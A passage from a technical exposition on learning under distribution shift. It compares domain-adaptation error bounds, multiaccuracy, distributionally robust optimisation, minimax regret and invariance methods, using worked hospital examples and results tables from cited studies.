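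These results assume that the model can represent the truth. When it can't, as in the two-drug example, an analyst who knows the target can fit a better linear model for it.

### The classical error bound for classifiers

Computer scientists who study domain adaptation often want a classifier that gives each individual the right label, and they don't necessarily assume that the only shift is covariate shift. Their standard guarantee covers any classifier h and any class F of rival classification rules:

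target error of h ≤ source error of h + λ + disc

The *joint error* λ is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single rule in F achieves. The *discrepancy*, disc, measures how much more often h can disagree with a rule in F on the target than on the source. It is the largest value, over all rules in F, of the share of target records on which the rule disagrees with h minus the same share for source records.

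To prove the bound, let f* be the rule that achieves λ. On the target, h can be wrong only where f* is wrong or where h and f* disagree. They disagree on the target at most disc more often than on the source, and on the source they disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding these up gives the bound.

A hospital can estimate the discrepancy from unlabelled records, but it can't estimate λ without labels. Methods that reweight the source to reduce the discrepancy may therefore increase λ without anyone noticing.

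### Shift multiaccuracy

Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, removes the source error from this guarantee. The key quantity is the *shift multiaccuracy error*, the largest value over all f in F of

(share of target records where h and f disagree) − (source error of f)

If this is at most ε, then h disagrees with each rule on the target at most ε more often than the source outcomes disagree with that rule. Applying this bound to f* shows that the target error of h is at most λ + ε. The definition uses no target labels.

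To achieve this, the source team can train a classifier that is multiaccurate on the source. Its shift multiaccuracy error is then at most its ordinary multiaccuracy error plus the discrepancy, so

target error of h ≤ multiaccuracy error of h + λ + disc

Training can make the multiaccuracy error very small, but the source error in the classical bound can't fall below that of the best possible classifier, however much data the team has.

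A classifier with a better guarantee can still make more errors. Suppose 30% of patients have a complication in both populations, the covariates don't help predict it, and F contains only "always predict a complication" and "never predict one". The best rule is wrong 30% of the time in each population, so λ is 60%. For the rule that never predicts a complication, the classical bound is 30% + 60% = 90%. A classifier that predicts a complication for a random 30% of patients has a multiaccuracy error of zero, so its bound is 60%. But it is wrong for 42% of patients, while the rule that never predicts a complication is wrong for 30%.

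The example also shows why such bounds are of little use for noisy outcomes. Even without any shift, λ is twice the error of the best rule, so for outcomes like death or voting, λ alone may exceed the error of always predicting the more common outcome. The bounds can be informative for tasks such as recognising clear pictures, where a good rule makes few mistakes.

### Learners that may refuse to answer

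In *Testable learning with distribution shift*, the learner receives labelled source records and unlabelled target records, then either outputs a classifier or rejects the target. The guarantee must hold with high probability for any classifier it outputs, and it must not reject the target if the source and target covariate distributions are identical.

Under the older definition, an accepted classifier could have a target error as high as λ plus the lowest source error in F, plus ε. Without a shift, this allows three times the error of the best classifier. Stavropoulos instead requires a shift multiaccuracy error of at most ε, which lowers the limit to twice that error. Meeting this requirement is at least as hard as ordinary learning without a shift, so known hardness results for ordinary learning carry over.

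The test multiplies the classifier's output by products of the covariates, up to some degree, and averages each result over the source and target populations. It rejects the target if any average differs too much between the two. This can be slow. For rules that compare a weighted sum of d normally distributed covariates with a threshold, the known methods take about d^(1/ε²) steps, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, and a broad family of algorithms needs at least about d^(1/ε) steps.

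The definition allows a learner to reject every target that differs from the source, even when its predictions would have been accurate. The hospital where 60% of patients are old would probably fail the test. A classifier that predicts the outcome at random with the correct rates would predict it for 18% of source patients and 34% of the hospital's, so one of the averages the test compares would differ by 16 percentage points. But the imputed mean for that hospital would be exactly right. Such a tester is therefore a poor substitute for a universally adaptable predictor, although a warning about unusual targets would be a useful addition to one.

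### When target data are worth having

One ridge-boosted predictor saves a lot of work when there are fifty targets, and it may lose little precision. There is less reason to prefer it when there is only one target and its records are available, because the analyst can then choose features that describe that particular shift, tune the penalty and inspect the weights.

A published predictor has an advantage under privacy rules, because the hospital never has to share its records. But domain adaptation doesn't always require individual records. To compute the ridge weights for a hospital, the source team needs only the hospital's average features, φₜ. So a hospital that may share averages but not individual records could still get an analysis designed for it.

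A hospital using a published predictor may also be unable to see that its weights are extreme, and with ridge boosting even the standard error may not reveal the problem. Suppose 10 of 1,000 source patients belong to a group that makes up half of a hospital's patients, and p₀ is 30 points too low for them. Their exact weight is 50. If the regression has an indicator for this group, a penalty of 50 reduces the weight to 8.3, so ridge boosting corrects only 5 of the 30 points, and the estimated mean for the hospital is still 12.5 points too low. If the group's outcome rate is near 50%, the standard error from the source outcomes would be only about 1.3 points, so the estimate would look precise. Without a penalty, the bias would disappear, but the standard error would be about 8 points.

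Unlabelled target data help most when overlap fails. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026) tested this in *Expectation Consistency Loss* with digit classifiers. MNIST and USPS contain handwritten digits, while SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. They used each dataset in turn as the target and trained on the other two. The table gives the calibration error of LeNet-5, a small neural network. Calibration error is the average gap, in percentage points, between the network's stated confidence and its accuracy.

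| Target | No correction | Correction with density-ratio weights | Dong and colleagues' method | Correction with target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 27.3 | 26.9 | 8.5 | 0.3 |
| USPS | 22.9 | 21.8 | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| SVHN | 61.9 | 63.7 | 21.5 | 1.0 |

Their method groups source and target pictures by the classifier's confidence. Within each group, it adjusts the network to reduce any difference between source and target pictures in the average chance of each label. The target pictures have no labels, so an extra part of the network, trained on source labels, estimates these chances.

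Handwritten digits include nothing like a photograph of a house number, so no reweighting of the source can imitate SVHN, and the theorem about universal adaptability doesn't apply. Seeing the target in advance makes a large difference here. Even so, a calibration error of 21.5 points is too large for anyone to rely on the stated confidence, and only target labels reduced it to about one point. Test-time adaptation might also help with similar changes, such as a new camera, but it has no labels to check its adjustments against either.

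A few target labels can also improve an existing predictor without retraining it. *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (van der Laan and Van Der Laan, 2026) estimates an average from a small labelled sample, a large unlabelled one and the predictions of any model. The method first recalibrates the predictions on the labelled sample, using a straight line or a rising curve, and then uses them in a doubly robust estimator. In simulations and real-data experiments, it often beat the original form of *prediction-powered inference*, which uses the same data and predictions without recalibration, and it matched or beat more refined versions.

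In the age example, if the predictions are accurate and the hospital has many unlabelled records, 100 labelled patients of its own give a standard error of about 4.3 points, compared with 2.2 points from the 1,000 source patients. The hospital would need about 400 labels to match the source. But its own labels would remain informative under concept shift, unlike the source labels.

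## Comparison with distributionally robust training

*Distributionally robust optimization*, or DRO, resembles universal adaptability more closely than domain adaptation does, because it also trains a predictor before anyone knows the target. The team decides which distributions a future target might have, collects them in a set U, and trains the predictor p that has the lowest expected loss on the worst of them:

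minimise over p the largest value of E_Q[ℓ(p(X), Y)] over all Q in U

The loss ℓ is often the squared error, (Y − p(X))².

### Which distributions to prepare for

A common choice of U is a ball, which contains every distribution within a fixed distance of the source. If the distance is a *divergence* such as chi-squared or Kullback–Leibler, the ball contains only reweightings of the source. The *Wasserstein distance* measures how far records would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, so a Wasserstein ball can also contain distributions that include patients slightly older than anyone in the study.

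Agarwal and Zhang (2022) point out in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* that most work on DRO lets covariates and outcomes change together, which gives the worst case a simple formula. Allowing both to change can distort predictions when only the covariates shift. Suppose all patients have the same covariates and 10% of them have a complication. If U allows any reweighting that at most doubles each record's weight, the complication rate in a target can range from 0% to 20%. The prediction with the lowest worst-case squared error is then 20%, twice the true rate. Kern and colleagues cite such risk-sensitive predictions as a reason to prefer multiaccuracy to DRO.

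*Group DRO* trains for the worst case over all mixtures of some named groups, such as age bands. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the groups' losses, so the worst mixture is always a single group, and the method minimises the loss of the group with the highest loss. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) credits the method to Sagawa and colleagues (2020).

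Agarwal and Zhang describe U by a class of weighting functions w, much like the auditing class C. If each w depends only on the covariates, every distribution in U is a covariate shift of the source, which makes the two approaches easy to compare:

- DRO with squared error minimises the largest value of Eₛ[w(X) · (Y − p(X))²].
- Multiaccuracy keeps | Eₛ[w(X) · (Y − p(X))] | below α for every w.

Squaring stops errors from cancelling, but it also counts the randomness of individual outcomes as error.

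### One prediction for two groups

In the age example, the outcome rate is 10% for the young and 50% for the old, and 20% of the source is old. Suppose the model can give only one prediction to everybody, and the target may have any age mix. In a group with outcome rate q, the expected squared error of a prediction p is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The term q(1 − q) is noise that no prediction can remove. It is 0.25 for the old and 0.09 for the young.

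| Prediction for everybody | Squared error, young | Squared error, old | Bias, young | Bias, old | What it minimises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 0.096 | 0.352 | +8 points | −32 points | Average squared error on the source |
| 30% | 0.130 | 0.290 | +20 points | −20 points | Worst-case bias |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 | +40 points | 0 | Worst-case squared error |

DRO gives 50% because outcomes are noisier for the old than for the young. Any lower prediction raises the squared error for the old above 0.25, while outcomes for the young have so little noise that even a prediction 40 points too high gives them a squared error no larger than that of the old. In the target that is 60% old, the true mean is 34%, so DRO's estimate is 16 points too high. Ordinary training on the source gives an estimate 16 points too low, and the prediction with the smallest worst-case bias is only 4 points too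 low.

In Agarwal and Zhang's original version of the example, the outcome is always 0.1 in one group and is 0 or 1 with equal probability in the other, and the only candidate predictions are 0.3 and 0.6. DRO selects 0.6, which is higher than the mean outcome in either group.

The same conflict can arise with a less restricted model. In the two-drug example, the complication rate was 60% for patients who took exactly one drug and 20% for everyone else, and no linear regression on the two drugs could improve on a constant. If the target can be any mix of the four groups, the constant with the smallest worst-case bias is 40%, halfway between the two rates. DRO with squared error raises the constant to 50%, because outcomes vary more at a 60% complication rate than at a 20% rate.

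### When the two aims agree

If the model can represent any function of the covariates and U contains only covariate shifts, the true outcome rates p*(x) solve both problems. They minimize expected squared error at every x, and therefore on every target, including the worst one. They also have zero bias under every weighting, so the two aims conflict only when the model is too simple or the sample is too small.

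DRO may have other solutions. Suppose a flexible model can make separate predictions for the young and the old. It must predict 50% for the old to keep the worst-case squared error at 0.25. But any prediction between 0% and 50% for the young keeps their error at or below 0.25, so the model can minimize the worst-case loss and still get their rate wrong. An audit of the young would reveal this bias.

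Group DRO also has difficulty with limited data, because a large neural network can fit every training record perfectly. The training loss is then zero in every group, so there is no worst group to improve.

### Subtracting the noise

Agarwal and Zhang propose *minimax regret optimization* (MRO), which minimises the worst *regret* instead of the worst loss. A model's regret on a distribution is its loss there minus the lowest loss any model in the same class achieves there. In the age example, the best constant for each group is the group's own rate, so the regret is (p − q)², and MRO gives 30%.

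As the number of records grows, MRO's worst-case regret can also approach its optimum faster than DRO's worst-case loss. If no density ratio exceeds B, Agarwal and Zhang prove that, with n records, MRO's worst-case regret exceeds the lowest possible value by on the order of B/√n. For squared error, the excess is on the order of B/n if the class contains the average of any two of its models. With B = 3 and 10,000 records, these amounts are 0.03 and 0.0003, ignoring constants. DRO's worst-case loss can't in general approach its optimum faster than 1/√n.

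However, MRO has to find the best model for every distribution in U before it can compute any regret. Hastings, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness*, avoid these separate fits. They argue that a robust predictor should stay close to the true rates on every distribution, and they replace the loss with a quantity called the *moment violation*:

minimise over p the largest value of E_D[2(Y − p(X)) · f(X) − c · f(X)²] over all D and f

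Here D ranges over the possible distributions, f ranges over a class of test functions, and c is a constant that the team chooses.

With c = 1, the moment violation is how much adding f(x) to the prediction would reduce the squared error on D, as the earlier formula for MCBoost's corrections shows. In the age example, when everybody gets a prediction of 30%, the best correction in either group is 20 points, which lowers the squared error there by 0.04. When everybody gets 50%, subtracting 40 points for the young lowers their squared error by 0.16. Predicting 30% is therefore better by this measure, which doesn't require estimating the noise. If the models form a linear space and f can be any model in it, the largest possible improvement equals the regret.

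With c = 0, only the bias term remains. If the class contains −f whenever it contains f, minimising the moment violation then makes the predictor as multiaccurate as possible on the worst distribution. Values of c between 0 and 1 are a compromise, but smaller values weaken the guarantee about individual predictions. At c = 0.5, Hastings and colleagues' bound on the worst-case squared distance from the true rates is about twice as large as at c = 1.

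### Multiaccuracy as a special case of DRO

Bruns-Smith and colleagues cite this work when they call multiaccuracy a special case of DRO. This is correct if DRO can use more than one loss. Suppose the losses are Y − p(X) and p(X) − Y, and the worst case is taken over both losses and a set of targets. The worst expected loss is then the largest bias in either direction. Both losses are needed because predicting 100% for everybody would minimise Y − p(X) alone. DRO usually has a single loss, such as squared error, and in that form it can conflict with multiaccuracy, as the age example shows.

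The framework in *Locally Adaptive Multi-Objective Learning* (Kaur, Gibbs and Jordan, 2026) helps explain the difference. It treats multiaccuracy, multicalibration and omniprediction as problems with many objectives, and assumes that a single prediction minimises every objective and brings each to zero or below. Predicting the true rates does this for bias and regret, but squared error stays above zero because outcomes are noisy.

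### Noisy labels in a photo collection

Hastings and colleagues compared the three methods on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The task was to tell blond hair from dark hair, and the four groups were the combinations of hair colour and sex. In a second version of the data, they replaced the labels of half the dark-haired people with labels chosen by coin flip. The table gives the largest regret in any group, in percentage points of lost accuracy.

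| Method | Original labels | Noisy labels | Training time, original labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 10.0 | 28.9 | 4 h 49 min |
| MRO | 10.0 | 10.0 | 12 h 30 min |
| Moment violation | 15.3 | 10.0 | 7 h 28 min |

The paper's summary lists 13.3 for moment violation instead of 15.3. The 13.3 figure is for blond men, while blond women had a regret of 15.3.

All blond men have the same label, so a model can classify them perfectly, and their regret equals their error rate. Under group DRO, their accuracy fell from 90% to 71% when noise was added to other people's labels. The noise comes from coin flips, half of which give the wrong label, so even the best model gets a quarter of the labels in the dark-haired groups wrong. Group DRO keeps giving those groups more weight because their error stays high, and gives too little to the blond men, whose error could still be reduced.

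With the original labels, moment violation did worse than both alternatives, so the experiment supports using it mainly when noise differs between groups. Its speed advantage over MRO should grow with the number of groups, because MRO needs an extra model for each one.

### Competing with the best rule in every group

*Multi-group learning* requires a single predictor to do nearly as well in each group as the best rule for that group, even if different groups have different best rules. For a class H of rival rules and a group g that makes up a share P_g of the population, the requirement is

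loss of p in g ≤ lowest loss in g of any rule in H + ε/√P_g

Multi-group learning is more demanding than minimising the loss of the worst-off group. In the age example, a flexible model trained by DRO could predict 50% for the young, but multi-group learning with squared error would not allow this if H contained a rule that predicts 10%.

*Multi-distribution learning* is a related problem in which several populations each supply labelled data and one model must do well even on the population where it performs worst. If fifty hospitals all had recorded outcomes, the team training the model could request more records from whichever hospital it was doing worst on. A team with only one source has to reweight the records it has.

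Panprediction extends multi-group learning to many losses at once. Balakrishnan and colleagues achieve it through *step calibration*, which limits the average bias among people in each group for whom p(x) ≤ v and h(x) ≤ w, for all thresholds v and w and every rival rule h.

If outcomes occurred at the predicted rates, choosing the best action for each prediction would be optimal for any loss. Step calibration ensures that real outcomes give nearly the same average loss as outcomes drawn at the predicted rates, both for the predictor's actions and for the rival rules. Checking thresholds is enough because step functions can approximate any loss whose total rise and fall is limited, including squared error and the error rate.

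The number of records needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so going from 10 groups to 1,000 at most triples it. A deterministic predictor needs about ε⁻³ records and a randomized one about ε⁻². The full theorem for deterministic predictors also includes a factor of γ^(−3/2), where γ is the smallest group's share, so a drop in that share from 4% to 1% requires about eight times as many records.

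Balakrishnan and colleagues also prove that multiaccuracy doesn't guarantee multi-group learning. Their counterexample, which resembles the earlier predictor that reversed a risk factor, is wrong about every patient, while a rival rule is always right. The counterexample is still multiaccurate for the single group "everybody" because its errors cancel.

Multi-group learning doesn't give multiaccuracy either. Suppose the loss is the error rate, and 10% of young people and 50% of old people have a complication. Never predicting a complication is the best rule for young people and as good as any other for old people, so it satisfies multi-group learning. But averaging its predictions gives an estimated complication rate of 0% for every target population.

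### Tests on tabular data

The evidence that DRO improves on ordinary training is mixed. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) cites earlier work that found several DRO methods ineffective against real shifts in tabular data. Hastings and colleagues mention similar failures of group DRO on large tasks, and one study they cite suggests that a few outliers can make group DRO training unstable.

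*Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) describes a test on census records of 47,621 people, in which the model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. The training data contained every level of education equally often, while the test data had the original mix. Accuracy in the worst-performing group was 8% with ordinary training and near 0% with standard DRO, for every setting of its robustness parameter. The groups depended on income as well as race, and one contained only Black people with high incomes, so a model that always predicts a low income would score 0% on it.

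*Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* (2025) simulated two to eight training populations that differed in the relation between covariates and outcomes. Group DRO had the largest worst-case squared error in every setting, larger even than an ordinary random forest's. A forest designed to minimise the worst-case error did much better than either. It therefore seems that minimising the worst loss was a sound aim and that the problem was how group DRO pursued it. However, group DRO's gradient-based training doesn't work for forests, so it used a different kind of model, which may explain part of the gap.

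Two newer methods have better results. *Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs* (2025) introduces a training algorithm called ALSO and tests it on 14 tabular datasets with shifted test data, rare classes or extreme outcomes. ALSO outperformed AdamW, a standard training algorithm, and other distributionally robust optimization methods on most of them.

Kim, Jo and Chae applied distributionally robust optimization (DRO) to TabPFN, a neural network that predicts a new record's outcome by taking a weighted vote among labelled records. In a simulation, two large groups made up 90% of the training data and two small groups made up the rest, while all four groups were equally common in the test data. TabPFN's average accuracy was about 66%, but its accuracy in the worst-off group was about 31%. For a typical member of a small group, records from the same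 group supplied 23% of the vote.

Group DRO was then used to adjust the part of the network that sets the weights, which holds only 0.016% of the network's parameters. The share of the vote that came from a small-group member's own group rose to 56%. On five real benchmarks, the adjusted network had substantially higher worst-group accuracy on average than the original, and its average accuracy across groups was competitive. The method doesn't need group labels, because it finds groups by clustering similar training records that have the same outcome.

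Grouping people by outcome can help a classifier detect rare cases, but it works poorly for estimating averages. Suppose the covariates carry no information about the outcome, and one group contains everyone with a complication and the other contains everyone else. The squared error of a prediction p is (1 − p)² in the first group and p² in the second. Group DRO minimizes the larger of the two, so it predicts 50% however rare complications are. Good worst-group accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model would estimate a hospital's average well.

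### When the worst loss is what matters

Regret can be a poor guide if one population happens to have an unusually good model. Agarwal and Zhang give an example with three models and two populations. With small numbers filled in, the losses are:

| Model | Population 1 | Population 2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.4 | 0.51 |

MRO selects model B for a 0.01 improvement in population 1, even though B does worse by 0.5 in population 2. DRO selects model C, which Agarwal and Zhang call arguably the right choice.

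DRO also makes sense when a team knows roughly how large a shift to expect. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) bounds the excess loss on a target at Wasserstein distance d from the source. For ordinary training, the bound contains the term L · d, where L limits how quickly the loss can change as records change. DRO with a ball of radius r reduces this term to L · (d − r), or to zero if the ball contains the target, but it adds a penalty that grows with r, so a larger ball helps only up to a point.

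Li and colleagues also compare DRO with *robust satisficing*, in which the team sets an acceptable loss on the source and the method limits how fast the loss can rise as the target moves further from the source. Their analysis favours DRO when the team knows the size of the shift but not its direction. Robust satisficing can do better when the team knows the direction but greatly underestimates the size.

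One study applies both methods to a network of sites that order stock before they know the demand and later cover shortages with transfers and emergency orders. When demand is higher than in the source data, the robust policies order more stock in advance and rely less on emergency measures. Because running out is expensive, such a planner needs to know more than the expected demand.

For a similar reason, noise that a forecaster would want to subtract can matter to whoever bears the loss. Suppose a blood bank must send the same number of units of blood to each of two hospitals. Hospital A always needs 10 units, while hospital B needs 0 or 20 with equal probability. Each missing unit adds 9 to the loss and each unused unit adds 1.

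| Units sent to each hospital | Expected cost at A | Expected cost at B | What it minimises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 50 | Bias as a forecast of demand |
| 18 | 8 | 18 | Worst-case regret |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | Worst-case loss |

Ten units is an unbiased forecast of demand at both hospitals, but sending that amount leaves hospital B 10 units short half the time. To keep the expected cost at either hospital as low as possible, the blood bank should send 20.

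## When the link between covariates and outcomes changes

The guarantees for target averages assume ignorability, meaning that people with the same covariates have the same chance of the outcome in the source and the target. Suppose that in the hospital where 60% of patients are old, only 30% of old patients have the outcome instead of 50%, perhaps because the hospital treats them better. The rate for young patients is still 10%, so the true mean is 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 30% = 22%. IPSW and imputation still give 34%, because both take their outcome rates from the source. The unadjusted source mean of 18% happens to be closer to the true mean.

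### What unlabelled records can't reveal

Suppose two target hospitals have the same mix of covariates but different outcome rates. An analyst with labelled source records and unlabelled target records has the same information about both hospitals, so any method gives both the same estimate, apart from sampling noise. If the true means are μ₁ and μ₂, the average error must be at least |μ₁ − μ₂|/2 at one of the hospitals. For means of 34% and 22%, that is 6 percentage points, and more records of the same kind don't reduce this minimum. If the target's outcome rates could be anything, no method could guarantee an error below 50 percentage points.

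Only an assumption or new data can fill this gap. Let pₛ(x) and pₜ(x) be the true outcome rates in the source and the target. Without ignorability, the bound for a multiaccurate predictor gains one term:

| Eₜ[p(X)] − μₜ | ≤ α + Δ + | Eₜ[pₜ(X) − pₛ(X)] |

In the example, the new term is 0.6 × 20 = 12 points. An analyst who is confident that no group's rate differs by more than 5 points can bound the term at 5 points. The term can also be zero under a large concept shift. If the young at this hospital had a rate of 40%, the true mean would be 34% after all.

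The definition of universal adaptability doesn't need ignorability, because it only compares the predictor with IPSW. For a propensity model with weights c(x), the difference between the two estimates is

Eₜ[p(X)] − Eₛ[c(X) · Y] = Eₛ[c(X) · (p(X) − Y)] + Eₛ[(w(X) − c(X)) · p(X)]

Multiaccuracy limits the first part to α, and the second is at most Δ. Neither part uses outcomes from the target, so the predictor stays within α + Δ of IPSW however the outcomes change. At this hospital, the predictor is 12 points off but still meets the definition, because IPSW is off by the same amount.

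### Unrecorded covariates

Concept shift often arises because something that affects the outcome is missing from the records. Suppose 90% of frail old people have the outcome and 10% of other old people do, in both populations. If half of the source's old people are frail, their overall rate is 50%. If a quarter of the target's are, the rate is 0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 10% = 30%. In general, for an unrecorded covariate u,

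Pr(Y | x, t) = Σ_u Pr(Y | x, u) · Pr(u | x, t)

The first factor is the same everywhere, but the second can differ between populations. If both hospitals recorded frailty, this would be ordinary covariate shift. Weights of 1.5 for frail old patients, 4.5 for other old patients and 0.5 for young patients would then give the correct 22%.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, found a case of this in US census data. They trained a model on 20,000 Californians to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Its accuracy was 10.3 points lower in Puerto Rico, and the largest differences were among college graduates in fields such as management and education. They suspected that language contributed to the gap, since most people in Puerto Rico speak Spanish. The census survey asks about English proficiency, but the standard dataset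 omits it. Adding it reduced the loss of accuracy to 2.1 points. It made no significant difference when the target was South Dakota.

Recording more covariates doesn't always solve the problem. Older patients at the target hospital might do better because of a new drug that nobody in the source takes. Adding the drug as a covariate then turns concept shift into a failure of overlap, because the source has no outcomes for people who take it.

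### How often outcomes change

Liu and colleagues also measured how much of a model's lost accuracy comes from concept shift. They used a decomposition from *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023), which compares the two populations on a shared mix of covariates that are common in both. Any change in accuracy on that mix counts as concept shift, and the rest as covariate shift. The table gives the seven pairs they examined most closely.

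| Prediction | Source → target | Accuracy lost (points) | Share from concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Moved house in the past year | Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Long taxi ride | New York → Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Severe road accident | California → Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
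| Income | Mostly young → mostly old Californians | 11.2 | 0% |

The last pair is artificial. They built it by resampling people by age, because they found so few natural examples in which covariate shift dominated.

Concept shift accounted for over half of the loss in 87.2% of the pairs with a loss of more than 8 points. Liu and colleagues say there were 169 such pairs, but elsewhere they use 169 for all the pairs in the seven settings, and 87.2% of 169 isn't a whole number. The true number is probably smaller. For example, 47 pairs would fit both this percentage and the 70.2% they report for pairs where concept shift caused over 60% of the loss. In a 2025 revision with 172 pairs from eight datasets, they again found that concept shift was the most common kind of shift, and robust training methods did no better than ordinary ones.

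These figures describe pairs of places where a model did badly, so they don't show how likely a randomly chosen hospital is to have a serious concept shift. They also concern the accuracy of individual predictions. An estimated average can stay accurate under such a shift if the changes cancel, as in the example where the young had a rate of 40%.

A team can't rely on a model's accuracy in the source population to predict its accuracy in the target. Liu and colleagues trained thousands of models and compared their accuracy in the two populations. In the five source-target pairs where concept shift dominated, source accuracy explained between 4% and 51% of the variation in target accuracy. In the other two pairs, it explained 75% and 84%. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, report a much stronger relationship, with a correlation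 of 0.81 across 15 tasks and 19 kinds of model. But they pooled tasks of very different difficulty, and a hard task gives low accuracy in both populations, so their result is compatible with a weak relationship within a single task.

TableShift also shows that the loss from distribution shift varies widely between tasks. The best ordinary model lost 34.5 points when it predicted whether students at unfamiliar schools would answer a question correctly, but only 2.6 points when it predicted voting in another US region and 1.3 when it predicted income. Gardner and colleagues included only tasks with a significant loss. They write that nearly all real shifts are an unknown mixture of several kinds, and they offer only exploratory results on how much each kind matters. Methods designed for robustness narrowed the gap between source and target but lowered accuracy on the source.

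*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) classifies four of eight business prediction tasks as a mixture of covariate and concept shift and the other four as mainly covariate shift. This evidence is weak because none of the measures in its table compares outcomes among records with the same covariates. Concept shift may be rarer in text, where the input contains most of what a person needs to assign the label. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) tested a toxicity classifier on internet comments that mention women. It found strong evidence that covariate shift lowered accuracy in at least one subgroup (p = 0.00 after rounding) and no evidence that a change in outcomes did (p = 0.83).

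The most relevant evidence for averages comes from experiments repeated at many laboratories. *Beyond Reweighting* (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2024) analysed 680 studies at 65 sites. Adjusting for participants' recorded covariates was often not enough to predict one site's result from another's, so something unrecorded also differed. However, this hidden shift was often no larger than the visible covariate shift when both were measured on a suitable common scale. A hospital could use such a pattern to widen its margin of error when its patients look very different from the source's. This doesn't contradict the impossibility argument, because the pattern is an extra assumption that happened to hold at those sites. It would fail for the hospital with the better treatment if that hospital's patients otherwise resembled the source's.

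### Weights that depend on the outcome

Wu and colleagues propose a way to prepare for concept shift in advance. They let the weighting functions depend on the outcome as well as the covariates. The density ratio becomes

w(x, y) = Pr(x, y | t) / Pr(x, y | s)

For the hospital where 30% of old patients have the outcome, the weight is 1.8 for old patients with the outcome, 4.2 for old patients without it and 0.5 for young patients. The weighted average of the source outcomes is 0.1 × 1.8 + 0.08 × 0.5 = 22%, which matches the hospital's actual outcome rate.

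The main step of the earlier proof now works without ignorability, because the weights already include the change in outcomes:

Eₜ[Y − p(X)] = Eₛ[w(X, Y) · (Y − p(X))]

So if a source team knew which outcome-dependent ratios to audit, it could limit the error on those targets too. The impossibility argument still applies, because nobody can learn these ratios from source labels and unlabelled target records. The team has to guess them or get them from other data.

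Wu and colleagues prove a limit on how much *relabelling* can improve a predictor that is multicalibrated under such weights (Theorem 3.1). Relabelling replaces each of the predictor's output values with another, such as changing every 50% to 30%. The multicalibration error is the squared weighted bias at each prediction value, averaged over the source. If this error is at most α and the auditing class contains a target's density ratio, no relabelling can lower the mean squared error on that target by more than 2√α. With α = 0.0001, the limit is 0.02. The limit holds because multicalibration under w(x, y) makes the predictor nearly calibrated on the target, and a calibrated predictor already gives the best value to each group of people who receive the same prediction.

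This guarantee is weaker than the covariate-shift bound, which compares the predictor with the best possible one. Under concept shift no single predictor can be best everywhere, since the right prediction for an old person is 50% in one place and 30% in another. The guarantee covers only how the predictor uses the distinctions it already makes, so a predictor can satisfy it without using a covariate that would help a great deal.

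### Invariance across several hospitals

Suppose the team has labelled data from two equally large hospitals, A and B. Doctors flag half of the old patients as high-risk. At a third hospital, C, flagged patients get intensive preventive care, so they do better than the others. The table gives the true outcome rates and the mean squared error among old patients for two predictors. One uses age and the flag, and predicts 80% for flagged old patients and 20% for other old patients, which are the average rates across A and B. The other uses only age and predicts 50% for all old patients.

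| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Old, flagged | 90% | 70% | 20% |
| Old, not flagged | 10% | 30% | 80% |
| Squared error with age and flag | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| Squared error with age only | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The age-only predictor is *invariant*, meaning that the best prediction for each group it distinguishes is the same at every hospital. The other predictor is not, because the people it gives a prediction of 80% have an actual rate of 90% in A and 70% in B. Researchers working on *invariant risk minimisation* look for invariant predictors because they expect stable relationships to reflect causes.

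Wu and colleagues show that this goal is equivalent to their version of multicalibration (Theorem 3.4). They pool the hospitals, or *environments*, and use each one's density ratio relative to the pool as a weighting function. If a predictor is multicalibrated with error α and gives different outputs to the groups it distinguishes, then its squared error in every environment is within 2√α of the lowest that any predictor distinguishing the same groups could achieve. Conversely, a predictor whose squared error is within α of that minimum in every environment has a multicalibration error of at most √(α/D), where D is the smallest environment's share of the pool. When α = 0, both conditions require the predictor to be calibrated in each environment separately.

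Theorem 4.2 describes which targets this covers. A calibrated predictor is exactly multicalibrated under a weighting function if and only if that function is a sum of multiples of the density ratios of targets where relabelling can't improve the predictor. A predictor that passes for A and B therefore also passes for every population whose density ratio is a sum of multiples of theirs, and the multiples can be negative. For example, multiplying the rates in B by 3.5 and subtracting 2.5 times the rates in A gives the rates in C, which are 20% for flagged old patients and 80% for the others. Data from two hospitals where the flag is useful to different degrees are thus enough to protect against a hospital where its meaning is reversed.

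The same calculation shows the method's limits. Old people have a rate of 50% in both A and B, so they also have a rate of 50% in every population built from A and B in this way. Those populations don't include the hospital with the better treatment, where the rate is 30%, and the age-only predictor is as wrong there as before. If the flag had been equally informative in A and B, the audit would have found no problem with it, and the team would have published the predictor that fails in C. The method needs training environments that differ in the same respects as future targets, so a study at a single hospital isn't enough.

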